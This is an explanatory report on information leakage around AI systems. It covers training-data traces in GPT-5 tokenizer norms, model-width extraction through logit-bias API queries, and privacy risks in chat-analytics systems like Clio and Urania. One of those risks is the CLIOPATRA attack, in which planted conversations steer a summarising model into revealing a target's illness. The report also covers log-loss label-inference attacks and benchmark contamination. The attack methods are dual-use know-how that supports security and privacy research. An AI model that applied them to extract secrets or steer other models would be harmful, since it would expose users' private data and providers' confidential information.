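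The researcher then took about 50 Chinese tokens with high norms and asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. A model receives each token as a single number, without its letters, so a model that can translate a token has presumably seen it in training. Of the 49 published entries, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too hard to translate. The researcher concluded that GPT-5 had trained on "phrases from adult websites".

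Readers objected that the phrases might not have come from such websites. Spammers put the same advertisements on hacked pages and in the subtitles of pirated films. Zhang and colleagues found a gambling phrase 67 times on one page of a Chinese news site in a public dataset, mostly at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text. The researcher suspected GitHub, a site for sharing code, which hosts both spam and lists of phrases to block. The models tended to recognise phrases with more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.45, but such phrases may be more common everywhere. The test is fairly good evidence that some of the phrases were in the training data, but weak evidence about where they came from.

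Readers also raised objections about the norms. The researcher had assumed that the low norms came from weight decay, a training method that steadily shrinks a model's parameters. One reader replied that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay, so the 936 tokens may have stayed near their starting values. The tokens would still have gone unused in training, but the researcher's suggestion that their norms could reveal the number of training steps would be wrong. Another reader asked whether the model used the same table of numbers to read and produce tokens, since training would then change even tokens that never appeared. The model card suggests that it did not. One table needs 201,088 × 2,880 numbers, or about 0.58 billion, and OpenAI gives a total of 1.16 billion for reading and producing tokens, enough for two tables.

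The findings are consistent with the model card, which does not mention filtering out spam or adult content. They add a few specific phrases to its very general description. One reader asked why this mattered, since AI companies are known to collect text from all over the internet. The researcher answered that the phrases showed room for better filtering.

### Recovering a model's width from its scores

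To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It calculates them from a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of that list is the model's width, which companies often keep secret because wider models usually have more parameters. If *g* is the list and *W* is a fixed table with one row for each token, then

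scores = *W* × *g*.

A few thousand responses can together reveal a model's exact width, although a single response reveals almost nothing about it. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₁ + *g*₂ and 2*g*₁ − *g*₂, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ vary with the prompt. One prompt might produce the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5, and another 1, 2, 3 and 0. The scores for any other prompt are then a combination of these two lists, such as their sum, 4, 3, 7 and 5. An attacker who doesn't know the width can find it by collecting lists of scores until new ones are always combinations of earlier ones. This happens after two lists in this example, and after 2,048 in a model with a width of 2,048.

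Two teams discovered this attack independently and published it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). Because of rounding errors, real lists are never perfect combinations of each other, so both teams used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to measure how much each new direction contributes. The contributions fall sharply once the number of directions exceeds the model's width. Carlini and colleagues came within 1 of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model was effectively using only 757 dimensions.

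Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But it also let users bias the scores of chosen tokens by up to 100, for example to make the model avoid or prefer certain words. An attacker could add 100 to the scores of four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the original top token. If a boosted token then had a log-probability of −1 and the original top token had −98, the boosted token was 97 ahead. Subtracting the bias of 100 showed that its true score was 3 below the top token's. By repeating this with other tokens, the attacker could recover as much of the list as needed.

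With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths they found were exactly right and asked them not to publish two of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the table *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
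| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The copied table was accurate only up to a transformation that the attack could not determine, and the rest of the model stayed hidden.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at a cost of under $1,000. From their data they estimated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty responses would push the count up. They added that most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters. Both the guess of 4,096 and any inference from width to parameter count are uncertain. The widths of babbage-002 and gpt-oss are not powers of two, and the two gpt-oss models have the same width although one has 117 billion parameters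 and the other 21 billion.

### What providers changed and what they still expose

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), major providers have since removed or restricted the bias setting, which all earlier attacks on width needed. OpenAI seems to have restricted it rather than removed it, at least until recently. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering biases together with the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker could then raise a token's bias in small steps until the model chose that token, and work out its original score from the bias needed.

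Many providers still return some scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that return the top 20 scores. An attacker who cannot set logit biases cannot choose which tokens' scores to see, so the 2024 attacks fail. But *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* presents a method that needs less access and estimates a model's depth and number of parameters as well as its width.

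Hiding the scores while still accepting biases is also an incomplete defence. An attacker can measure the gap between two tokens' scores by finding the bias that makes the model switch from one to the other. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding errors from adding the bias to a score can also reveal the scores themselves. Under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, 52 queries are enough to recover a pair of scores exactly. They tested the method on 11 public models and, in a separate experiment, copied the output layer of a small one, up to a transformation, using only the tokens it chose. They have not shown that the method works on a commercial service.

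### Using the same traces to check on developers

Knowing a model's width does little direct harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits to customers outweigh the drawbacks for providers. The space that a model's scores occupy can also help identify the model. When Finlayson and colleagues tested this on a small open model, its scores fitted the space of the version that produced them, but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it in training.

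A customer could use this to detect a provider's unannounced changes. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. But the company can avoid a match by retraining the model slightly, so a failed match doesn't rule out a breach.

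Outsiders can use tokenizers to check training data. The order of merges can show that a developer gave little weight to certain languages, which may help explain why a model serves their speakers badly. A website's owner can look for the site's rare strings in a vocabulary. Such evidence could matter in disputes like Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, which alleges that the company trained its models on Reddit users' data without permission. It would probably not settle a dispute alone, because the best attack misses most websites at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and a developer can reply that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data.

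Developers can also withhold or remove this evidence. Anthropic chose not to publish Claude 3's tokenizer, which made it harder to check the mix of languages in the model's training data. If a provider removes the logit bias option from its API to hide a model's width, customers also lose their means of noticing that the model has changed.

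## What can published usage statistics reveal about the people who use an AI system?

Usage reports can expose facts about a model's customers, just as tokenizers and scores expose facts about the company that built it. Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, relationships and employers' plans. Anthropic's Clio, now Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system for turning such conversations into statistics.

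### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these stages:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups, or clusters. A large run can produce thousands.
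3. **Minimum group size.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, and some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
5. **Automated check.** A model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that get a 1 or a 2.

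Text graded 1 could identify one person or a handful of people, and text graded 2 could identify a particular organisation or community. A grade of 3 means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a grade of 5 means it contains no identifying details. Processing 100,000 conversations this way, without anyone having to read them, cost an estimated $49 in 2024.

To test the protections, Tamkin and colleagues graded material from 5,000 conversations at several stages. About 10 percent of the original conversations got a 1 or a 2, as did 1.5 percent of the extracted answers and none of the cluster descriptions. The grading model correctly judged 98 percent of 1,237 test descriptions, roughly half of which the researchers had altered to include invented private details. These tests measured how often private details get through by accident, since nobody in them was trying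 to cause a leak. Tamkin and colleagues did not offer a mathematical guarantee, which they considered difficult to apply to rich free-text descriptions.

A system that quotes its users is much riskier. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum group size of 25 combined with automatic redaction stopped every leak, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The test was easy for the redaction software, which looked for patterns that matched the planted strings. It would miss a description that identified someone by job, town and the date of a post.

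Anthropic's privacy claims about Clio apply only to research and product analysis. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company runs a different version for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results to individual accounts.

### How other companies' systems compare

Annamalai and colleagues reviewed the systems behind other companies' usage reports. The system most like Clio is Microsoft's, which the company used to study health conversations with its Copilot assistant. It removes identifying details, has a language model summarise each conversation without repeating the user's words, and then groups the summaries and names the groups. A language model also does the grouping, so instructions hidden in a conversation might influence which group it is put in.

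After software removes identifying details, five classifiers in OpenAI's system assign each conversation labels from fixed lists of up to 333 options, and the system produces no free-text descriptions. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. A fixed label cannot contain a name or a password, but the published totals can still reveal information about an individual user. An attacker with 99 accounts could in principle bring a group with one real user up to the 100-user minimum, then subtract the 99 known conversations from the published total.

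Google's ATLAS system removes contact details, financial records, health information and similar material from each conversation, then summarises it in two steps and assigns it to categories. Annamalai and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries are free text or fixed labels. They argue that attacks using planted conversations could work on all three systems, but they have not tried to attack any of them.

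### Exposing one person's illness

CLIOPATRA is an attack on a local copy of Clio that uses 49 planted conversations, one short of the minimum group size. For the attack to work, these conversations must get through the extraction stage largely unchanged, land in the same cluster as the target's conversation, and steer the model that writes the cluster's description.

For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues invented their targets. They took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and added one in which an invented user discussed a patient's symptoms and medical history. They repeated this for 100 patients, each with one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom. It also had the list of possible diseases and knew how the system was set up. Given only those three facts about the patient and the list of diseases,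 Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease correctly 22 percent of the time, which is the baseline.

The table shows results for copies of Clio built with four model families. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and the abstention rate is the share of targets for which the attacker declines to guess. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
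| Target joined the planted conversations | 89 | 46 | 52 | 43 |
| Success, word search plus guessing | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Success, language model plus guessing | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Precision, word search without guessing | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstention rate, word search without guessing | 35 | 81 | 80 | 83 |

The word search looks for a description that matches the patient's known details and names one of the 47 diseases. If it finds none, the attacker can use the baseline guess or abstain. In the stronger version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads all the descriptions and infers the most likely disease.

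The success rates include many answers that did not come from a leak. On the Claude version, the word search got 34 patients right, but it found only 17 of those diseases in the descriptions and guessed the rest. The 17 it found are the more serious result, because the attacker knew which answers to trust and all of them were right. The baseline was right about four of those patients. When the attack didn't guess, it was wrong only once, on the Qwen version, because the extraction model had recorded a different disease from the one in the conversation.

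Much of the difference between model families arises at the extraction stage. An attacker cannot recover a disease that the model dropped at this stage. Despite its instructions, the Claude model kept the patient's sex in 53 percent of its answers and the disease in 49 percent. The Qwen model kept the disease in 73 percent, but Anthropic had written the instructions for Claude models.

The attack also works on a smaller share of targets in larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms and attacked the Claude version, the word search found the disease for 26 percent of targets among 1,000 real conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so a larger dataset had more and narrower clusters, and the target was less likely to share one with the planted text. The word search gave few answers at 100,000 conversations,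 but all of them were correct.

An attacker who does not know the minimum group size can plant more copies. With 1,000 copies among 100,000 conversations, the target's conversation landed in the same cluster as the copies 9 percent of the time on the Claude version, compared with 5 percent for 49 copies. But the model that writes the cluster's description reads only 50 of its conversations, so the extra copies lower the chance that it reads the target's to about 5 percent. Together, these odds mean the attack could expose at most about one target in 200.

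### Why the automated check missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated check on 163 descriptions across the four model families. The attack had extracted a disease from each description, but the check flagged none of them, and more than half got a 5, the best possible grade. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader for every family made no difference.

The grader's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and sex were common demographic facts, and that the illnesses were generic. This is a defensible reading of the scale. Most readers could not identify anyone from a description that mentions a 52-year-old woman with night sweats and tuberculosis. But a colleague who already knows her age and symptoms, and has planted conversations to match, learns from it that she has tuberculosis. The grader is given only the description, so even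 a much better model could not account for what a reader already knows.

Clio's instructions mention names, places and contact details, so one could object that Tamkin and colleagues never promised it would hide age, sex or disease. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues made much broader claims, and that their attack also extracted API keys, which are secret by any definition.

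They also built a stealthier version, with varied wording in the planted conversations and a description that looks like an ordinary request. On the Claude version, the abstention rate rose only from 74 to 75 percent, and precision stayed at 100 percent. Age, sex or symptoms appeared in at most 15 percent of the stealthier version's descriptions, instead of all of them. This suggests that a human reviewer might miss the leak too, though the researchers did not test reviewers.

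In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, calls CLIOPATRA a clever new take on an old attack, since researchers have known for decades that planted records can defeat minimum group sizes. Desfontaines adds that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had good security, and analysed only a sample. But Desfontaines criticises Anthropic's privacy analysis for relying on none of this and presenting the design as private in itself. Anthropic has since published cluster descriptions from a pilot with outside researchers, which weakens the argument that the data was not shared publicly.

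### The 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

The pilot involved Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes it was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

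Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic then ran them on Claude conversations and gave the researchers only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic excluded business customers from the samples.

Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description before sharing it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they redacted or removed 1.9 percent of the clusters in the Stanford study, 3.3 percent in Oxford's and 1.8 percent in METR's. These clusters covered 3.0 to 4.3 percent of each study's conversations. The company withheld descriptions of how users got round Claude's safeguards, but shared most other evidence of misuse.

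It also dropped all the answers to one Oxford question, because the wording may have produced misleading descriptions. A model required to report a problem in every conversation will report one, however minor, and the cluster's description may then exaggerate it. So even someone who correctly links a person to a cluster may draw a false conclusion about what that person did.

Before the release, Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to re-identify users. The lab re-identified no one, but it linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description still contained distinctive phrases from the software.

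Many unrelated people use that project, so the link exposed no particular person or organisation. A description that revealed a company's internal tool would be more serious, but Anthropic considers that very unlikely because such a tool would form a cluster only if many unrelated people used it. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the lab's method on future releases.

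The audit is good evidence about outsiders who only read the published data. It did not test CLIOPATRA, because the lab received the clusters after Anthropic had finished the runs, too late to plant anything.

### What Anthropic counts as a leak

Anthropic gave the auditors a threat model, which sets out the attackers and harms the system should guard against. The updated version lists four harms. An attacker might link a named person to their use of Claude, or learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a medical condition. An attacker might also learn something about the members of a small group, such as a local congregation, or connect a recognisable company with its unannounced product plans. Anthropic treats the last harm as a matter of commercial confidentiality, but still aims to prevent it.

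The document does not count broad patterns, such as some Claude users looking for jobs, as leaks. There is no fixed size below which a set of candidates becomes a problem. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters little if the cluster is about liking swimming, but much more if it is about ending a relationship.

These protections do not cover Anthropic's own commercial information. Tamkin and colleagues noted that competitors can learn about a provider's customers from usage data, and they published the most common uses of Claude knowing that this might harm the company commercially.

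The threat model also covers suppressed counts, which Clio hides because they include too few users. Readers can sometimes work them out from the other figures. Suppose a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures rate the user's frustration "low" in 70 percent and "medium" in 29 percent. The one remaining conversation must be "high". In a cluster of 1,000, the same figures rounded to whole percentages would leave anywhere from 0 to 20 conversations rated "high".

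Anthropic does not count this as a harm unless it leads to one of the four on its list. That seems reasonable if nobody can tell whose conversation it was, but a further breakdown could help someone work it out. Suppose the company also published the frustration levels for the 99 conversations in English, and the remaining one was in Icelandic. Subtracting those figures from the figures for all 100 would show that the Icelandic speaker was highly frustrated, and a colleague might know who that was.

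The attacker in the threat model is a competent outsider who knows how Clio works and has the most capable AI models available. But their side information is limited to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media and public records. A relative, colleague or former partner may know far more and have a stronger motive. The attacker in CLIOPATRA might learn a symptom from a friend of the target.

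### Is planting conversations practical?

Anthropic considered attackers who plant conversations and decided they were not a serious risk. An outsider would not know what question the researchers were asking, and Anthropic announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so the outsider would not know when to plant conversations either. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster of their own, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic accepts that this is possible, but thinks the effort would far exceed any gain to the attacker.

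Annamalai and colleagues respond that opening Clio to outside researchers changes who might attack it. A researcher on a study, or an acquaintance of one, could know its questions and design in advance. The threat model includes a malicious researcher who might slip harmful questions into a study, but not one who might also plant conversations. They also doubt that the number of conversations required is a barrier, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already send them in bulk. They think a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

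The response is convincing about timing and automated review, since the check missed 163 descriptions. Random sampling is harder to overcome. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to have 49 selected, which a network of automated accounts might manage. But the target's conversation would have only a one in 1,000 chance of selection, however many conversations the attacker planted. If the attack then worked 2 percent of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be one in 50,000.

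Sampling gives less protection to someone who discusses the same illness with Claude every day, since each conversation is another chance to be selected. It also gives less protection when an attacker targets thousands of people at once and does not care which of them are exposed. Annamalai and colleagues tested one target at a time and do not know how well different sets of planted conversations would work together.

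### Google's approach with differential privacy

Google's Urania adds random noise at the points where private facts could enter the results, so its protection does not depend on a language model recognising them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe the method:

1. Urania converts each conversation into a list of numbers, and a noisy version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters.
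2. It counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the count, and drops the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200.
4. Urania counts how often each keyword came up, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

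Instructions hidden in a conversation can therefore affect only which five keywords that conversation contributes. An API key cannot appear in a description unless it is on the keyword list. If the part of ε that covers keywords is 1, the noise in each keyword's count has a standard deviation of about 7, which easily hides one person's mention of a disease. If that part is 5, the standard deviation is only about 1.4.

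Knop and Liu (2025) write in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the differential privacy guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, even under attacks with hidden instructions. This claim is too strong unless ε is small. Annamalai and colleagues tried the CLIOPATRA attack on a worst-case version of Urania in which the keyword list consisted of the possible diseases. The table gives the attack's precision in percent.

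| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 51 | 15 | 35 | 48 |

At ε = 50, the Qwen version gave no protection against a confident attacker.

Smaller values of ε make the descriptions less useful. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The ε in this table is the sum over all steps.

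| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 as ε decreased from 17 to 5. The main cause was the noisy clustering, which placed some centres so badly that no conversations were near them. Less common topics may have been affected most, but Liu and colleagues could not tell which ones disappeared. Even ε = 5 is a weak guarantee, since it allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 148.

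Urania did better on other tests, but those tests are weaker evidence. Language models comparing descriptions from the two systems chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because frequent keywords led to more concise and focused text. But both systems averaged below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Knop and Liu also report an AUC of 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the copy of Clio in a membership inference test. That attack barely worked on either system, and CLIOPATRA later extracted far more from Clio.

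Tucker-Ray and colleagues nevertheless kept the total ε to 0.04 or less in their report on image generation. It helped that they had 2.1 million conversations, because the noise needed for a count does not grow with the number of people in it. They also selected conversations at random, which strengthens the guarantee because any one conversation was probably left out. If each conversation has a probability *q* of selection, and the analysis of the sample satisfies ε, the guarantee for the whole collection is

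ε′ = log(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1)).

For example, if *q* is 1 percent and ε is 1.6, ε′ is about 0.04. Anthropic's random sampling helps in a similar way, but without noise it cannot provide such a guarantee, because a selected conversation may still leak in full. Because of the noise in their data, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not precisely compare the language people used in different kinds of request.

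Two newer Google methods are designed to lose less detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy clustering with a language model that proposes topics from noisy keyword counts and sorts the conversations into them. When ε is very small, few keywords survive and the model relies on its general knowledge, so the topics still make sense but reflect less of what users discussed. Cohen and colleagues found that the method worked better than Urania overall, especially at small ε.

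*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want answered, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. It releases a table of artificial records whose statistics resemble those of the real conversations. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions were right 12.7 percentage points more often, on average, than those of the strongest alternative. It still had difficulty with questions about long conversations that shift between topics.

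## What can published evaluation results reveal?

The test scores that AI developers and competition organisers publish can reveal a test's hidden answers. Scores can also give clues about what a model was trained on, and safety results can help people who want to misuse the model.

### How one score can reveal every answer

Many competitions ask entrants for probabilities and report a log-loss, for which lower is better. If *qᵢ* is the probability that an entrant gave to the correct answer on item *i*, then for *n* items

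log-loss = −(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *qₙ*) ÷ *n*.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single exact score can reveal every answer in a test of any size, if the attacker submits the right probabilities. Suppose a test has three yes-or-no items, and the attacker submits 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 as the probabilities of "yes". The odds of "yes" are then 2, 3 and 5 to 1, all prime numbers.

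1. If the answer to the first item is "yes", *q*₁ is 2/3, and if it is "no", *q*₁ is 1/3. In the same way, *q*₂ is 3/4 or 1/4, and *q*₃ is 5/6 or 1/6.
2. Multiplying the three together always gives a fraction with 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 at the bottom. The number at the top is the product of the primes for the "yes" items, because each "no" contributes only a 1.
3. The attacker can calculate that product from the score, as 72 × e^(−3 × log-loss).
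4. A score of 0.658 gives 72 × e^(−1.974), or about 10.
5. The only way to make 10 from these primes is 2 × 5, so items 1 and 3 are "yes" and item 2 is "no".

The method works for longer tests because every whole number has only one set of prime factors. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or even look at the questions.

In practice, the number of digits in the score limits how many answers it can reveal. A score with five digits has at most 100,000 possible values, but 20 yes-or-no items have more than a million possible sets of answers. An attacker can get around this limit by working in batches and entering a prediction of 50 percent for every item outside the current batch, so that those items add a known amount to the score whatever their answers are.

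Whitehill used batches in the Kaggle cancer-screening contest, where entrants had to sort 512 images into three categories. Most entries tested six images at a time, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers. After 98 entries, Whitehill had all 512 answers and a log-loss of 0.00000. Kaggle's limit of five entries a day spread the attack over about three weeks but did not prevent it.

The final ranking used a larger test set, and Kaggle had never published scores for three-quarters of it. Whitehill fell to 225th place. Holding back part of a test protects the prize but not the answers that have already leaked. Such leaks matter more when the answers are facts about people, such as diagnoses. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) considers a case where the hidden answers are whether each record was in a model's training data. If a privacy-auditing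 tool reports the log-loss of an attacker's guesses, one score can reveal the membership of many records at once.

### What rounding, noise and limits on entries can stop

Rounding scores weakens the attack considerably. Whitehill simulated a test with three possible answers per item, so random guessing would get 33 percent right. The attack recovered 93.6 percent of the answers from scores with five decimal places, 59.4 percent with three and 38.8 percent with one. But scores with one decimal place would also hide most of the real differences between good entries. Rounding also gives little protection to a very short test. In the three-item example, all eight possible scores still differ after rounding to one decimal place.

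An organiser can also add noise to the scores, but the attacker may be able to choose probabilities that spread the possible scores further apart. According to *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), exact recovery from one score requires the possible scores to be at least twice the maximum error apart. With three items and an error of up to 0.1, probabilities of 0.68, 0.82 and 0.95 meet this requirement.

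Longer tests are harder to attack this way, because each answer has less effect on the average. Competitions often stop entrants from submitting probabilities below a limit such as 10⁻¹⁵. With that limit, one answer in a 512-item test can change the log-loss by at most about 0.07, so an error of up to 0.1 in the reported score could hide it. An attacker who combines many entries might still recover the answers, just as attackers can reconstruct records from many noisy totals. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore recommend differential privacy, with the amount of noise based on how many scores the organiser will release.

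Publishing only accuracy, the share of answers that are right, slows the attacker down. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes an attack that submits random yes-or-no answers and reverses all of them if fewer than half are right. On a test of 1,000 items, the resulting entry typically has about 513 right answers. The attacker then combines many such entries by majority vote on each item. In Zheng's simulation, the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 entries. At five entries a day, that would take more than six months, so a daily limit works much better against this attack than against log-loss attacks.

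Exact ranks can still reveal which submitted answers are correct when the scores are hidden. In Zheng's attack, the attacker opens two accounts, changes one answer at a time, and checks whether one account overtakes the other.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule that gives attackers much less feedback. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the margin is 0.01 and a team's best accuracy is 0.70, an entry that scores 0.705 still shows as 0.70. Random entries rarely beat the previous best by that much, so the attacker learns almost nothing from most of them. With this margin, a team's displayed score can improve at most 100 times.

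Blum and Hardt proved that, under this rule, the error in a team's displayed score grows only very slowly with the number of entries. But the guarantee needs a large test. Zheng calculates that keeping the error within 0.1 takes roughly 1,000 items, and within 0.01 roughly a million. The guarantee also applies only to scores with a fixed range, such as accuracy, and not to log-loss, which has no upper limit. And it assumes that each team has one account. The leaderboard always shows an account's first score, so an attacker who opens a new account for every entry gets as much feedback as without the rule. To address this, Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each entry with the existing places on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own best score.

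### How scores can expose training data

Benchmarks are public tests that developers use to compare models. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score may reflect memory more than ability. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, but they can compare its scores on the public questions and on new ones that should be equally difficult. A higher score on the public questions suggests that the model has seen them.

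*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' success rates on 89 public coding tasks with their success rates on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8 percent of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5 percent of attempts at the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The gaps suggest that both models were overfitted to the original tasks. But their developers may have trained them on similar tasks without using the test itself, or the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

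The same study found more direct evidence in four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four problems of a coding test called HumanEval, with their official solutions and a typing error from the original. The table gives the share of HumanEval that each model recited, and its average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every recited item wrong.

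| Base model | HumanEval recited | Average score | Recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the final column probably understates its ability, since the model might have solved some of the recited problems anyway. A model can also reproduce a question exactly without having memorized it. All four models reproduced about 13 or 14 percent of another test, WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can write one from the other.

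Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to know some hidden grading rules. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task never mentions them. Textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so this example alone could reflect musical knowledge. But general knowledge less easily explains why the model stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, when its predecessor did so on only one.

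A model can score higher on a test's original questions than on rewritten ones even if it never trained on the test, because rewriting can make questions harder or less natural. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites an analysis by Xiao and Cheng of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in which models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 percentage points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases. To correct for this effect, Opoku and Banahene also rewrite a set of questions that have never been published, and use the gap on those to estimate how much rewriting alone affects a model's score. With this correction, they found no clear sign that five open models had been exposed to a mathematics test or a science test.

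A model trained on a benchmark's questions may still show only a small gap between its accuracy on the original wording and on paraphrases. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two would show only the 6-point difference and miss about three-quarters of the effect.

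Writing entirely new questions avoids this problem. Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems matched in style and difficulty to a public test called GSM8K. Some families of models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, while others did about equally well on both sets. But this design cannot distinguish models that memorised the test from models trained on many similar problems.

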